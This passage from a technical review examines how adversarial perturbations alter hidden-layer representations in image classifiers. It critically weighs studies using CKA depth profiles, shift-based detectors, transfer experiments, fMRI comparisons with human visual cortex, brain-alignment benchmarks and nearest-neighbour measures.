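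A depth profile starts close to 1 in almost any network, because CKA measures the perturbation relative to the differences between images. Colour values in CIFAR-10 typically vary by about 60 brightness steps from one image to another, while a perturbation limit of 8/255 allows a change of at most eight. A high score at an early layer therefore means that the perturbation is still relatively small, but the features may have changed in ways that matter at later layers.

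### Depth profiles of standard and robust networks

Cianfarani and colleagues drew depth profiles for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and for ResNets on ImageNette and on ImageWoof, a harder ten-class subset of ImageNet made up of dog breeds. They attacked the networks using PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the other two datasets.

In networks with standard training, CKA between clean and perturbed features fell to nearly zero by the final layer. On ImageNette and ImageWoof, up to the first third of the layers were almost unaffected. A third is at the high end, because in a wider comparison of architectures, clean and perturbed features differed in all but the first few layers.

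In adversarially trained networks, the score stayed high until about the last ten layers. Cianfarani and colleagues count every convolution, normalisation, activation and pooling step as a layer, so their 28-layer network has about 80. The last ten probably contain only two or three convolutions. The same kind of attack halves this network's accuracy on test images, so a network can misclassify many images even when the score is high through most of its layers.

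A CKA score near zero also doesn't show whether the perturbed images are still clustered. If an untargeted attack on the ideal collapsed network spread each class's images evenly over the wrong clusters, CKA between the clean and perturbed features would be 1/81, or 0.012, even though the perturbed images would be as tightly clustered as before. Scattering the images at random could give an equally low score. The near-zero scores are what one would expect from the regrouping Su and colleagues found, but they can't confirm it.

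Robust networks differed from standard ones on clean images too. In a standard network, CKA between layers is high within a block of neighbouring layers and low outside it. In a robust network, even distant layers resemble one another, and the blocks fade further as the training budget grows. If each layer changes the features only a little, it has less opportunity to amplify a small difference, which may partly explain why robust networks diverge so late. Perturbed images, by contrast, made the blocks in standard networks more distinct, even in narrow networks that showed little block structure on clean images.

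Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, tested whether these profiles depend on learning from labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns, without using labels, to give two altered versions of the same picture similar features and different pictures dissimilar ones. A linear classifier then learns the labels from those features. The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with contrastive learning, with a version of it that uses labels to choose the similar pairs, and with ordinary supervised learning.

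The profiles had much the same shape in all three cases. In networks with standard training, the features of clean and perturbed images became very dissimilar towards the final layers, and adversarial training removed most of the difference. The contrastive network was a partial exception, because after adversarial training without labels, the similarity between its clean and perturbed features dropped in the middle layers, and it was less robust than the others. Further adversarial training of the whole network with labels reduced the drop and improved robustness.

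Ghofrani and colleagues conclude that making clean and perturbed features more similar, especially near the end of the network, improves robustness. But they changed the training method or its budget, which affected both similarity and robustness, so they did not test the effect of similarity by itself. In the adversarially trained Wide ResNets that Cianfarani and colleagues studied, clean and perturbed features diverged more in wider networks, yet accuracy under attack rose from 42.9% in the narrowest network to 48.9% in the widest. Higher similarity therefore doesn't always accompany greater robustness, even among networks trained in the same way.

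### Does divergence always come late?

Cianfarani and colleagues used only CKA to profile perturbed images. They tried two other similarity measures, but only on clean images, so studies with different measures are a useful check on these profiles.

Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024), in *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, used t-SNE to plot each layer's features in two dimensions. They counted a perturbed image as overlapping with its original if the two were closer in the plot than the original was to any clean image of another class, and calculated the share of overlapping pairs at each layer. One of their two networks was a Wide ResNet of the same design as Cianfarani's, with standard training. The other, DENSER, had ten convolutional layers and an architecture found by evolutionary search.

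In the Wide ResNet, almost all pairs overlapped in the early layers. The share of overlapping pairs fell sharply in the last of the network's three groups of residual blocks, and with a budget of 8/255 it was close to zero after that group's first block. Divergence began well before the final convolution, though still in the last third of the network. Divergence came slightly later with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, which is much smaller, since changing every colour value by 8/255 produces a perturbation of length 1.7.

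In DENSER, by contrast, the share of overlapping pairs at 8/255 dropped markedly at an early convolution, returned almost to 1 in later layers, and then fell to zero at the last convolution. The early dip may be an artefact of t-SNE. If it is real, clean and perturbed features can separate and come together again, presumably because later layers are insensitive to some of the directions in which the features differed. Valentim and colleagues used one trained network per architecture and could not reproduce the Wide ResNet's results when they retrained it, so the layer at which features diverge may depend on the training run as well as the architecture.

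Vision transformers, which have a very different design, provide another test. A transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each as a vector called a token. An additional classification token gathers information from the patches layer by layer, and the final classifier takes this token as input. In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) compared each of 500 ImageNet images with its perturbed copy in ViT-B, a 12-layer transformer, by measuring the cosine between their classification tokens. The attack changes an image until its final features match those of a chosen image from another class.

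The cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed images' classification tokens stayed high in layers 0 to 2, declined gradually in layers 3 to 8, and fell sharply in layers 9 to 11, where the perturbed image came to resemble the target. That resemblance is expected, since the attack optimises for it. The high similarity in the first layers is also expected. The classification token enters the network as the same learned vector for every image, so even unrelated images should have similar ones there. The patch tokens are better evidence that the network represents the two images similarly early on, because they carry image content from the start. In the early layers, 80 to 100% of them had a cosine of at least 0.8 with their clean counterparts.

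Similarity declined unevenly within each layer. A transformer layer first lets the tokens exchange information through attention, then processes each token separately in a small network called an MLP. The MLP outputs diverged noticeably in the middle layers, and the attention outputs diverged strongly in the later ones. The residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept the tokens more similar to the originals. A similarity profile therefore depends on where within a layer one records the features.

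Islam and colleagues also ranked the neurons in each layer by activation multiplied by gradient, a rough measure of their influence on the output. They counted those that ranked in the top 2% for a perturbed image but not for its clean original. The share was small in the first layers, reached 60 to 70% in the late ones, and dropped sharply at the end. They infer that the changes behind the wrong label are latent from the early layers on. They built a defence that multiplies the activations of such neurons by a small factor, and report 77.8% accuracy on adversarial examples.

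Early changes must matter in one sense, because a perturbation can reach the late layers only through the early ones. A depth profile shows where the disturbance becomes large, which may be well after it becomes decisive. The defence is more informative because it intervenes on particular neurons, but an attacker who knew about it could optimise against the modified network.

### Detecting attacks from a few large shifts

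If features jump at particular layers, the jumps could reveal an attack. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, assume that at a small number of layers $k$,

$$\frac{1}{D_{k+1}}\|z_{k+1}(x')-z_{k+1}(x)\|^2 \;\gg\; \frac{1}{D_k}\|z_k(x')-z_k(x)\|^2,$$

where $z_k$ is the output of layer $k$ and $D_k$ its number of values, and that elsewhere the two sides are about equal. Unlike CKA, this comparison depends on the scale of each layer's activations. A layer that simply multiplied all its inputs by ten would count as a large shift.

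A detector doesn't have the clean original, so it can't measure these shifts directly. Yun and colleagues instead trained small networks on clean images to reconstruct the features of earlier layers from the last hidden layer. A large reconstruction error, concentrated in a few layers, marks an image as suspicious. A second test, for the logit layer, which produces the class scores, slightly alters the image and compares the change in the output with the change in the hidden features. The table gives their results for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 as the percentage chance that a random adversarial image gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one; guessing would give 50.

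| Attack | Reconstruction test | Logit-layer test |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 99.93 | 97.50 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.99 | 97.08 |
| AutoAttack | 99.99 | 99.60 |
| PGD | 96.89 | 98.61 |
| Square Attack | 85.38 | 97.47 |

The first three attacks produced sharp peaks in reconstruction error at particular layers. PGD and Square Attack produced smoother curves, closer to those of clean images. Yun and colleagues conclude that these two attacks mainly affect the logit layer and leave the hidden features largely intact.

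That conclusion conflicts with the depth profiles, which show PGD drastically changing the hidden features of standard networks. This may be because the reconstruction test measures whether the layers are consistent with one another. If PGD makes a cat look like a dog consistently across the later layers, the last layer will predict the earlier ones well, and the error will stay low however far the features have moved. A smooth curve could therefore be a sign of regrouping. The distinction between the two kinds of attack is also unreliable. The budgets differed (0.05 for the fast gradient sign method and 0.02 for PGD, on a scale from 0 to 1), and with a DenseNet-121 on ImageNet the reconstruction test detected PGD better than it detected the fast gradient sign method.

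Yun and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to evade it. With a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean images, robust accuracy was 75.4% at a perturbation budget of 0.01 but 33.7% at 8/255. Large shifts at a few layers are common in successful attacks, but evidently an attack can succeed without them.

### Do transferred attacks work through the same features?

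An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, which is called transfer. CKA can compare features from different networks, so it can test whether a transferred perturbation changes both networks in the same way. Cianfarani and colleagues made adversarial examples on one Wide ResNet, ran them through others of different widths, and measured how often each network labelled them correctly. These are four of the combinations:

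| Attacked network | Network tested | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on transferred images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, width 10 | Standard, width 5 | 95% | 4% |
| Robust, width 10 | Robust, width 5 | 86% | 63% |
| Robust, width 10 | Standard, width 10 | 95% | 79% |
| Standard, width 10 | Robust, width 10 | 88% | 88% |

They then computed CKA between the two networks' features for the same perturbed images. When both networks were standard or both were robust, similarity was high in the early layers and declined in the later ones. Between a robust source and a standard target, it dropped immediately after the first layer. They attribute the poor transfer from robust to standard networks to this difference, and argue that the perturbation distorts the two networks' features in very different ways.

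Cianfarani and colleagues' clean-image results weaken their argument. CKA between robust and standard networks was already very low without any attack, so a low score on perturbed images may only reflect how differently the two networks represent pictures in general. Isolating the perturbation's effect would require comparing the change it causes in each network. The accuracies don't fit the explanation neatly either. Examples from the robust network transferred weakly to the standard one but still lowered its accuracy by 16 points, whereas examples from the standard network did not measurably lower the robust network's accuracy. The paper plots no profile for transfer from standard to robust networks.

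*Revisit Similarity of Neural Network Representations From Graph Perspective* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) included the clean baseline. It treats a similarity matrix as a graph in which each image is a node and the cosine between two images is the strength of their link. CKA uses all the links, while the paper's measure keeps only each image's five strongest, then averages the cosine between corresponding rows of the two matrices. The measure therefore reflects which images are close neighbours and is less affected by the many weak similarities between unrelated images.

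Chen and colleagues attacked a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10 and ran the perturbed images through three other VGG networks with different initial weights. On clean images, the features of the attacked network and the others were fairly similar at all depths. On perturbed images they were not, although the researchers report that these images fooled the other networks too. They conclude that transfer doesn't depend on activating the same features, which is hard to reconcile with theories that attribute transfer to a feature geometry the networks share.

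However, the attacks succeeded on only 41 to 56% of images in the network they targeted, so each batch of 100 mixed successes with failures. Two networks may also mislabel the same image of a cat differently, one as a dog and the other as a frog. The image would then have different neighbours in each network, even if the same early features started the error in both. Analysing separately the images on which both networks make the same mistake would give a clearer answer.

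Chen and colleagues also compared different attacks on the same network, and found that they all produced similar features in the shallow layers and less similar ones in deeper layers. In the deep layers, targeted attacks, which all aimed at the same wrong label, resembled one another less than untargeted attacks did. The researchers had expected the opposite. Their explanation is that an untargeted attack only weakens the features of the original class, while a targeted attack also adds features of the new one, and different attacks add them differently.

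This result may be an artefact of the measure. When an attack moves all images towards a single class, they lie close together, and which five are nearest to any one image depends on small accidental differences. Two attacks could then yield quite different neighbours while having almost the same effect. Untargeted attacks that fail on half the images leave many images among their original neighbours, which raises the similarity between attacks.

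### How CKA can mislead

CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the features vary most. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component, deleting some of the components gives a CKA with the original features of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda_i^2}}.$$

Suppose one component has ten times the variance of each of nine others. Deleting all nine removes 47% of the total variance and most of the information needed to tell ten classes apart, but CKA between the original and reduced representations is still 0.96. Ding and colleagues demonstrated this kind of failure in 2021. Cianfarani and colleagues summarise that result as showing that CKA is insensitive to the deletion of principal components that correlate strongly with accuracy.

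Cianfarani and colleagues state that this doesn't affect the way they use CKA. That is reasonable for their low scores, since missing some changes wouldn't make CKA fall to zero. But it does affect their high scores. An attack can change a label by moving the penultimate features along only one direction, and if the features normally vary little in that direction, CKA can stay high. The finding that early layers are "largely unaffected" is therefore weaker than the finding that late layers diverge. Su and colleagues' simple classifier labelled only about 40% of adversarial examples correctly at the early layers, which is another reason to be cautious about the early-layer finding.

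CKA can also fall when nothing important has changed. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports that Davari and colleagues found CKA sensitive to moving part of the data in ways that leave the classes linearly separable. In the paper's own test, CKA declined steadily as such a shift grew. In the collapsed ten-class network, if the images of one class move three times the length of their class mean in a direction that doesn't affect the class scores, CKA falls from 1 to 0.62. As the distance increases further, CKA approaches one third.

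Stretching distances unevenly has a similar effect. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two sets of features can rank all the distances between images identically, so that every image has the same nearest neighbours in both, and still score low on CKA. *Contravariance Theory* constructs pairs of networks that compute the same function even though the CKA between their features approaches zero. Such mismatches are a greater risk when comparing separately trained networks than when comparing clean and perturbed images in one network, where both versions share the same units and scales.

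The comparison within one network has its own weakness, because CKA, like the similarity matrix, does not change when representations are rotated or reflected. In the four-image example, CKA is 1 when all four images swap sides and accuracy is 0%, 0.02 when two cross and accuracy is 50%, and 0.79 when none cross and accuracy is 100%. The circular targeted attack would also leave CKA at 1 if it moved each collapsed class exactly onto the next one. CKA might therefore fall to zero with depth for one attack but stay high for another that lowers accuracy just as much.

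Using several measures can rule out some of these problems. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, did so for an earlier claim by Jones and colleagues, based largely on CKA, that robust networks converge on nearly the same features whatever their architecture. They compared the penultimate features of different networks with the same degree of robustness. Besides CKA, they used three measures:

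- Procrustes distance rotates one set of features to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what difference remains.
- Jaccard similarity is the overlap between each image's ten nearest neighbours in the two networks.
- Representation topology divergence compares how the points connect into clusters and loops.

For any one dataset, the measures broadly agreed, so the claim was not an artefact of CKA. The results depended more on the dataset than on the measure. On ImageNet, networks became more similar as robustness increased, but with ordinary images from CIFAR-10 or a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only Jaccard similarity correlated significantly with robustness. This also limits the conclusion Ghofrani and colleagues drew from CKA on CIFAR images, that adversarial training leads to a universal set of features.

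On ordinary images, robust networks agreed less on labels as their robustness increased. Klabunde and colleagues separated the ImageNet images on which two networks agreed from those on which they disagreed. The features were more similar for the images on which the networks disagreed, according to the measures that consider all the images together. Only Jaccard similarity was slightly lower. Retraining the final classifiers made the predictions more alike, so much of the disagreement came from the last layer's weights, which comparisons of hidden features don't measure.

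All four measures are unaffected by rotation, reflection, overall scale and a common shift, so they can agree even if classes have swapped places. Comparing each perturbed image's vector directly with the original's, as Islam and colleagues did, would detect the swap.

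## Comparing network responses with human brain responses

The measures described so far compare a network only with itself or with other networks. Comparing it with the human brain is also useful, because people usually see a perturbed image as nearly the same as the original. If the brain also responds to both versions in nearly the same way, then the layers where a network's responses to them diverge are where it stops treating the images as a person would. Two research groups tested this by showing people clean and altered images in a brain scanner.

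### Representational similarity analysis

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity, at thousands of points in the brain. A visual area's response to an image is therefore a vector, like the activations of a hidden layer. But no point in the brain corresponds to a particular network unit, so the two vectors can't be compared directly.

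Representational similarity analysis compares tables of similarities instead. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe the procedure:

1. Show the same images to the person and the network.
2. For each brain region and each layer, calculate how much the responses $r_i$ and $r_j$ to every pair of images differ. A common measure is $D_{ij} = 1 - \mathrm{corr}(r_i, r_j)$, where corr is the Pearson correlation. The resulting table is a representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM.
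3. Correlate the RDMs with one another, counting each pair of images once.
4. Test whether the correlations exceed chance, for instance by shuffling the image labels many times.

A representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) is much like a similarity matrix, except that larger entries mean less similar responses. Each entry is one minus the Pearson correlation between two response vectors, so it can range from 0 to 2. The Pearson correlation is the cosine between the two vectors after subtracting from each its own average over all units.

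For the third step, Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlations, because blood oxygen may not rise in proportion to neural activity. One of these is Kendall's $\tau_A$. It takes every two entries of the first RDM and checks whether the second RDM puts them in the same order:

$$\tau_A = \frac{\text{same order} - \text{opposite order}}{\text{all comparisons}}.$$

With 48 images, an RDM has 1,128 different entries, which makes 635,628 pairs of entries to compare. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no relation.

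Noise in the scanner lowers these correlations. Suppose two scans of the same person viewing the same images give RDMs that correlate at only 0.1. Even a noiseless model with exactly the right arrangement of images would correlate with one scan at only about 0.32, the square root of 0.1. Nili and colleagues' toolbox therefore estimates a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given the noise in the data. A network has no scanner noise, so a low correlation in a network can't be explained that way.

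Reordering the units leaves a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) unchanged, because the correlation between two response patterns doesn't depend on the order of the units. This is useful for comparing a brain with a network, since they have no units in common. Within one network, an RDM can stay the same even when classes swap representations, as can a similarity matrix.

### AlexNet and three volunteers

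Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks*, published the full version of a study they had first released in 2018. They chose 40 photographs of dogs, birds, cars, fruits and aquatic animals, all of which AlexNet labelled correctly with more than 99% confidence. They then made two altered images for each photograph:

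- An adversarial interference image is the photograph with faint noise added. People still recognise the object, but AlexNet gives it a wrong label.
- An adversarial noise image starts from the average of all ImageNet photographs. The researchers adjusted its pixels until AlexNet gave it the photograph's label with more than 99% confidence. To people it looks like meaningless noise.

Only the interference images are adversarial examples in the usual sense, since the noise images are not made by slightly changing an existing image. The two types are useful together because people group the interference image, but not the noise image, with the photograph, and AlexNet does the reverse.

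Three volunteers, including one of the paper's authors, saw each of the 120 images ten times. For every visual area and every AlexNet layer, Zhang and colleagues built three 40 × 40 RDMs, one per image type. They then correlated the RDM of the photographs with each of the other two. They compared the pattern of results in the brain and AlexNet, but did not correlate the brain's RDMs with AlexNet's.

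| Where | Photographs and interference images | Photographs and noise images | More similar to the photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, five visual areas | Above chance in almost all areas | Above chance in 4 of 15 tests | Interference images, in every area |
| AlexNet, layers 1–2 | Above chance | Not above chance | Interference images |
| AlexNet, layers 3–6 | Above chance | Above chance | Interference images |
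| AlexNet, layer 7 | Above chance | Above chance | No significant difference |
| AlexNet, layer 8 (output) | Above chance | Above chance | Noise images |

The brain's responses thus matched what people see. AlexNet's hidden layers did not match its labels, because in every layer before the output they represented the interference images as more similar to the photographs, or at least no less similar. Zhang and colleagues found this astonishing. They assume that if two images look alike to a system, some population of neurons in it must represent them similarly, and they found no such population in AlexNet before the last layer.

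That assumption is too strong for a classifier, because a label depends on a few directions in the feature space, while an RDM reflects all of them. A noise image could share the features that decide the label "dog" with a dog photograph and differ from it in everything else. The result also reverses gradually across layers, not just at the last one. Similarity to the interference images fell with depth while similarity to the noise images rose, and the two were already statistically indistinguishable at layer 7. This is consistent with the late divergence that depth profiles show.

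How the researchers made the interference images also matters. For the scanner, they repeatedly added random noise of up to five brightness steps per pixel, keeping it whenever it made the chosen wrong label more likely, and stopped when that label's probability passed 50%. They also made images with gradients, which gave similar results in AlexNet, but these looked so much like the photographs that people in the scanner would effectively have seen the same picture twice. In the preprint, by contrast, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2018) describe only interference images that they optimised until the wrong label's probability passed 99%.

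A brain can hardly respond differently to changes the eye doesn't register, so the brain result for interference images is mainly a check that the scanner can detect a similarity that ought to be there. The scanner did detect it, which makes the low similarity for noise images more believable.

Three people are too few to generalise from. The p-values for the difference between the two image types (below 0.0001) come from resampling points within each person's brain, so they don't measure how much people vary. Zhang and colleagues calculated that their sample gave an average statistical power of 0.818, just above the conventional 0.8. But power was below 0.8 in three of the five areas, and they calculated that reaching it there would have required a fourth person. They also based the calculation on the effect they had just observed, so it can't independently confirm that the sample was large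 enough.

The researchers linked the two systems more directly with encoding models, which predict the response at each point in the brain from a weighted sum of AlexNet's units. They fitted these models to the 40 photographs. In 113 of 120 cases, the models also predicted responses to the interference images better than chance, but in 111 of 120 they failed to do so for the noise images. The success on interference images is weaker evidence than it seems, because each one produces nearly the same brain response as its photograph and, in most layers, fairly similar network features. A model that had only memorised the 40 responses could therefore do well on them.

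### Two attacks and random noise in the scanner

In *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019) used standard attacks and more participants. They used 48 pictures, divided equally among human faces, animal faces, natural objects and artificial objects. They attacked VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, with PGD and with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the gap between class scores. Both attacks aimed to make the network label the images "gibbon". As a control, they added Gaussian noise to a further set of images.

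Fourteen people saw each image for 0.3 seconds, twice in each of the four conditions. Han and colleagues built RDMs for six brain regions and eight groups of network layers, then compared the brain RDMs with the network RDMs using Kendall's $\tau_A$.

In the network, both attacks disrupted the last three layers most and left the convolutional layers' RDMs closer to those for clean images. Gaussian noise had a weaker effect, spread over all layers. The disruption in the last layers is unsurprising, since the attacks moved 48 different pictures towards one label.

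For the brain, Han and colleagues used as a reference the network's RDM for clean images, averaged over all layers. They tested whether the brain's RDMs in each condition correlated with it:

| Images people saw | Regions with a significant positive correlation |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0 of 6 |
| PGD | 6 of 6 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 3 of 6 |
| Gaussian noise | 0 of 6 |

The three regions for the Carlini–Wagner attack were the first two visual areas and the fusiform gyrus, which responds to faces. Han and colleagues conclude that the brain may represent adversarial perturbations differently from random noise, even though people don't notice. They suggest that a mechanism higher in the visual system corrects the disturbance.

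The first row of the table casts doubt on this. Brain responses to clean images should resemble the network's responses to the same clean images at least as well as responses to attacked ones do, and Han and colleagues cite earlier studies that found such a resemblance. Their own comparison found none in any of the six regions, so the unexpected similarity it did find is weak evidence. When they reversed the comparison and used the average human RDM as the reference, they found the expected resemblance, but mainly in the network's last layer.

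The comparisons within the brain are just as puzzling. The average human RDM for clean images had small but significant negative correlations with the RDMs for all three altered sets. Images that look nearly the same should give a positive correlation, or one near zero if the data are too noisy. Zhang and colleagues found clearly positive correlations for their interference images, and they showed each image five times as often. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their fMRI signal was weak compared with the noise.

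It is also uncertain whether the two attacks differ, because finding significance in six regions for one and three for the other does not test the difference between them. The PGD images also contained a lot of random noise. The attack could change each colour value by up to 48 of 255 brightness steps, six times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and it started from random noise spread evenly over that range. A typical colour value therefore began about 28 steps from the original, and the attack could then move it by at most 20. Han and colleagues chose the strength of the Gaussian noise by eye, so it did not match the attacks in size. An effect of the amount or texture of the noise could therefore be mistaken for an effect of its adversarial design.

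Both groups studied old networks with standard training. An adversarially trained network would make a useful comparison because its features change much less under attack. If its RDMs for clean and attacked images stayed similar through most layers, as the brain's should, that would link robustness to a more human pattern of responses.

### How far people resist the perturbations

Han and colleagues asked people to press a button when two successive pictures were both animate or both inanimate. Accuracy was 97.5% for clean images, 97.7% for PGD, 96.6% for Carlini–Wagner and 99.2% for Gaussian noise, and the differences were not significant. But the task was so easy that a slight influence of the perturbations would not have shown up.

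Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used a more sensitive test. They showed people two perturbed versions of the same picture, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a given class, such as a cat. One version was perturbed to make networks more likely to classify it as that class. In one experiment, the other version carried the same perturbation flipped left to right, so it was equally strong but no longer matched the picture. Across three experiments with nearly 400 people each, and perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, people chose the version perturbed towards the named class slightly more often than chance. The average bias was about 4 to 6 percentage points and grew with the budget.

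The perturbations therefore carry some information that people can use, although the original picture dominates what they see. A small difference in brain responses, like the one Han and colleagues reported, is plausible, but this doesn't show that their measurement detected it. An ideal human-like network should also not be completely unaffected by the perturbation.

People may also find some meaning in adversarial noise images. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight experiments in which people guessed the label a network had given an image. Participants chose that label over relevant alternatives more often than chance, even for images described as unrecognisable. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) counters that the agreement between people and networks is weak and depends on the choice of images and the design of the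 experiment.

### Does resemblance to the brain make a network robust?

If robustness came from representing images as people do, networks that resemble the brain more closely should be harder to attack. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tested this on 118 models in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*. They measured resemblance with Brain-Score, a library of 106 benchmarks. Some of these compare models with recordings from primate visual cortex or with human behaviour, and others test models on tasks such as recognising distorted images. They measured robustness on ImageNet using AutoAttack with very small perturbation budgets (0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255), because larger ones would have reduced too many models to similar, low scores.

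Networks' average similarity to brain recordings was a poor guide to their robustness, explaining at most 13% of the variation. Similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% at the smallest perturbation budget and had no significant relation to robustness at the two larger ones.

Some individual benchmarks correlated much more strongly with robustness. Robust models tended to match recordings of how the first two visual areas respond to textures, and to classify objects by shape when shape and texture conflicted. These kinds of resemblance may therefore matter. However, 106 benchmarks and three perturbation budgets give 318 correlations, and about 16 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance if none were real. The correlations also don't show whether responding to texture as the brain does makes a model robust, or whether some forms of training produce both.

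Hoak and colleagues left out seven models with a first stage designed to imitate the primary visual cortex because AutoAttack would not run on them. They suggest that earlier reports may have overstated these models' robustness, for the same reason that gradient masking misleads other tests. Leaving them out removed some of the most deliberately brain-like models from the comparison.

In *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested FlyNet, a network whose 45,669 model neurons are connected according to a map of the fly's visual system. A decoder reads FlyNet's activity to predict whether an approaching object will hit the fly. The researchers optimised the texture on the object's surface until the decoder no longer predicted a collision. Against every type of attack they compared, FlyNet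 was less robust than two similar networks without the detailed wiring, so copying a biological circuit did not by itself provide protection.

The researchers then compared the attack with reverse-phi, an illusion in which inverting the contrast between video frames makes motion seem to reverse. The illusion works on both people and flies. Because all the responses came from the same 5,768 model neurons, the researchers could correlate the response vectors directly instead of using RDMs, which would have let them detect an exchange of places. The response to the adversarial texture correlated at 0.874 with the response to the illusion, compared with 0.834 for the original texture. A texture altered again to restore the correct answer still correlated at 0.864, so three quarters of the increase remained.

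A further experiment gives better evidence of a shared cause. The illusion reverses the delayed correlation in brightness between neighbouring points, a simple statistic of the input that motion-sensitive neurons rely on. Garcia-Duran and colleagues optimised textures to lower this statistic without using the network, and the predicted probability of a collision fell to about 0.3. When they raised the statistic, the probability stayed above 0.8. Since the illusion deceives living flies, researchers could test whether these textures also deceive them.

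## Measuring where a single perturbed image lies among natural images

A similarity matrix or a CKA score summarises a whole batch, so it can hide large differences between individual images. Some perturbed images may lie deep in the cluster of a wrong class, while others in the same batch lie far from any natural image. To locate a single image, researchers compare its features at a layer with those of clean images at the same layer. In a joint matrix of clean and perturbed images, these comparisons are in a single row of the block $Q'Q^{\top}$.

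The main ways to locate a perturbed image among natural images are to measure its distance to whole classes, look up the labels of its nearest clean neighbours, or estimate the density and dimensionality of the clean images around it. These methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same image.

### Distance to the true and the predicted class

The simplest measurements are the perturbed image's average distance to the clean images of its true class and its average distance to those of the class it is mistaken for. Features have different scales at different layers, so each average needs to be divided by a typical distance between clean images at the same layer.

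Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, did this on a large scale. For each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, they made ten perturbed versions, aimed at the ten classes to which the networks gave the lowest average probability. The attack worked on AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 together. It had no fixed budget, only a penalty on the size of the change. For a perturbed image $x^*$ with true class $y$ and target class $y^*$, they computed

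$$r_1 = \frac{\bar d\big(\phi(x^*),\, \Phi_y\big)}{\bar d\big(\Phi_y,\, \Phi_y\big)}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{\bar d\big(\phi(x^*),\, \Phi_{y^*}\big)}{\bar d\big(\Phi_y,\, \Phi_{y^*}\big)}.$$

$\phi$ gives the features at the last convolutional layer, $\Phi_y$ is the set of features of all clean images in class $y$, and $\bar d$ is the average Euclidean distance over all pairs. Both ratios average 1 for clean images of class $y$. If $r_1$ is above 1, the perturbed image is further from its own class than the members of that class are from one another. If $r_2$ is below 1, the image is closer to the target class than images of its true class usually are.

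| Network | Average $r_1$ | Average $r_2$ | $r_1$ after retraining | $r_2$ after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.07 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| VGG-16 | 1.26 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.34 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

In all three networks, the perturbed images moved away from their own class and towards the target, as Su and colleagues found for class means. The values of $r_1$ look small because every distance includes the spread of the class. If $\sigma$ is the typical distance of a class member from the class mean, and we treat average distances as root mean squares, the perturbed image's distance from that mean is $\sigma\sqrt{2r_1^2-1}$. This is about $1.1\sigma$ for AlexNet and $1.6\sigma$ for ResNet-18.

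The second ratio alone isn't enough to tell whether an image has reached the target class. For a genuine member of that class, $r_2$ equals the typical distance within a class divided by the typical distance between the two classes. This is 0.77 if the classes are 1.3 times as far apart as images within one class, but 0.5 if they are twice as far apart. An $r_2$ of 0.76 could therefore mean that the image has reached the target class or that it is only part of the way there.

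Dong and colleagues also tested how typical the perturbed images were of their new class. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the training features of each class and computed each image's probability density under the class the network assigned to it. A random perturbed image had a lower density than a random clean one 82% of the time in AlexNet, 85% in VGG-16 and 93% in ResNet-18, where 50% would mean no difference. Most perturbed images had moved towards the target class but were still unusual for it.

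Single units changed in a similar way. One unit in VGG-16 responded to the heads of birds in clean photographs. The perturbed images that activated it most showed all sorts of objects, and most had "bird" as their wrong label. Perturbed photographs of real birds did not activate it strongly.

The last two columns of the table come from networks that the researchers retrained on perturbed images, with a penalty on the distance between each image's clean and perturbed features. The ratios returned most of the way to 1, but they were measured on images perturbed for the original networks. The retrained networks labelled 41 to 46% of those images correctly, but only 4 to 10% under a new single-step attack with a budget of 5/255. Perturbations made for the retrained networks might well have moved the features further.

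### Labels of the nearest neighbours

Average distances treat a class as one cloud, although it may consist of several groups. Looking up the nearest clean images avoids this. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, proceed as follows:

1. Record the features of all training images at every layer.
2. At each layer, find the 75 training images whose features are closest to those of the test image.
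3. Count how many different labels these neighbours have, and how many of them match the network's final label.
4. Compare the number of mismatches with the numbers for clean images held back from training. The result is a "credibility" score, which is low if few clean images have so many mismatches.

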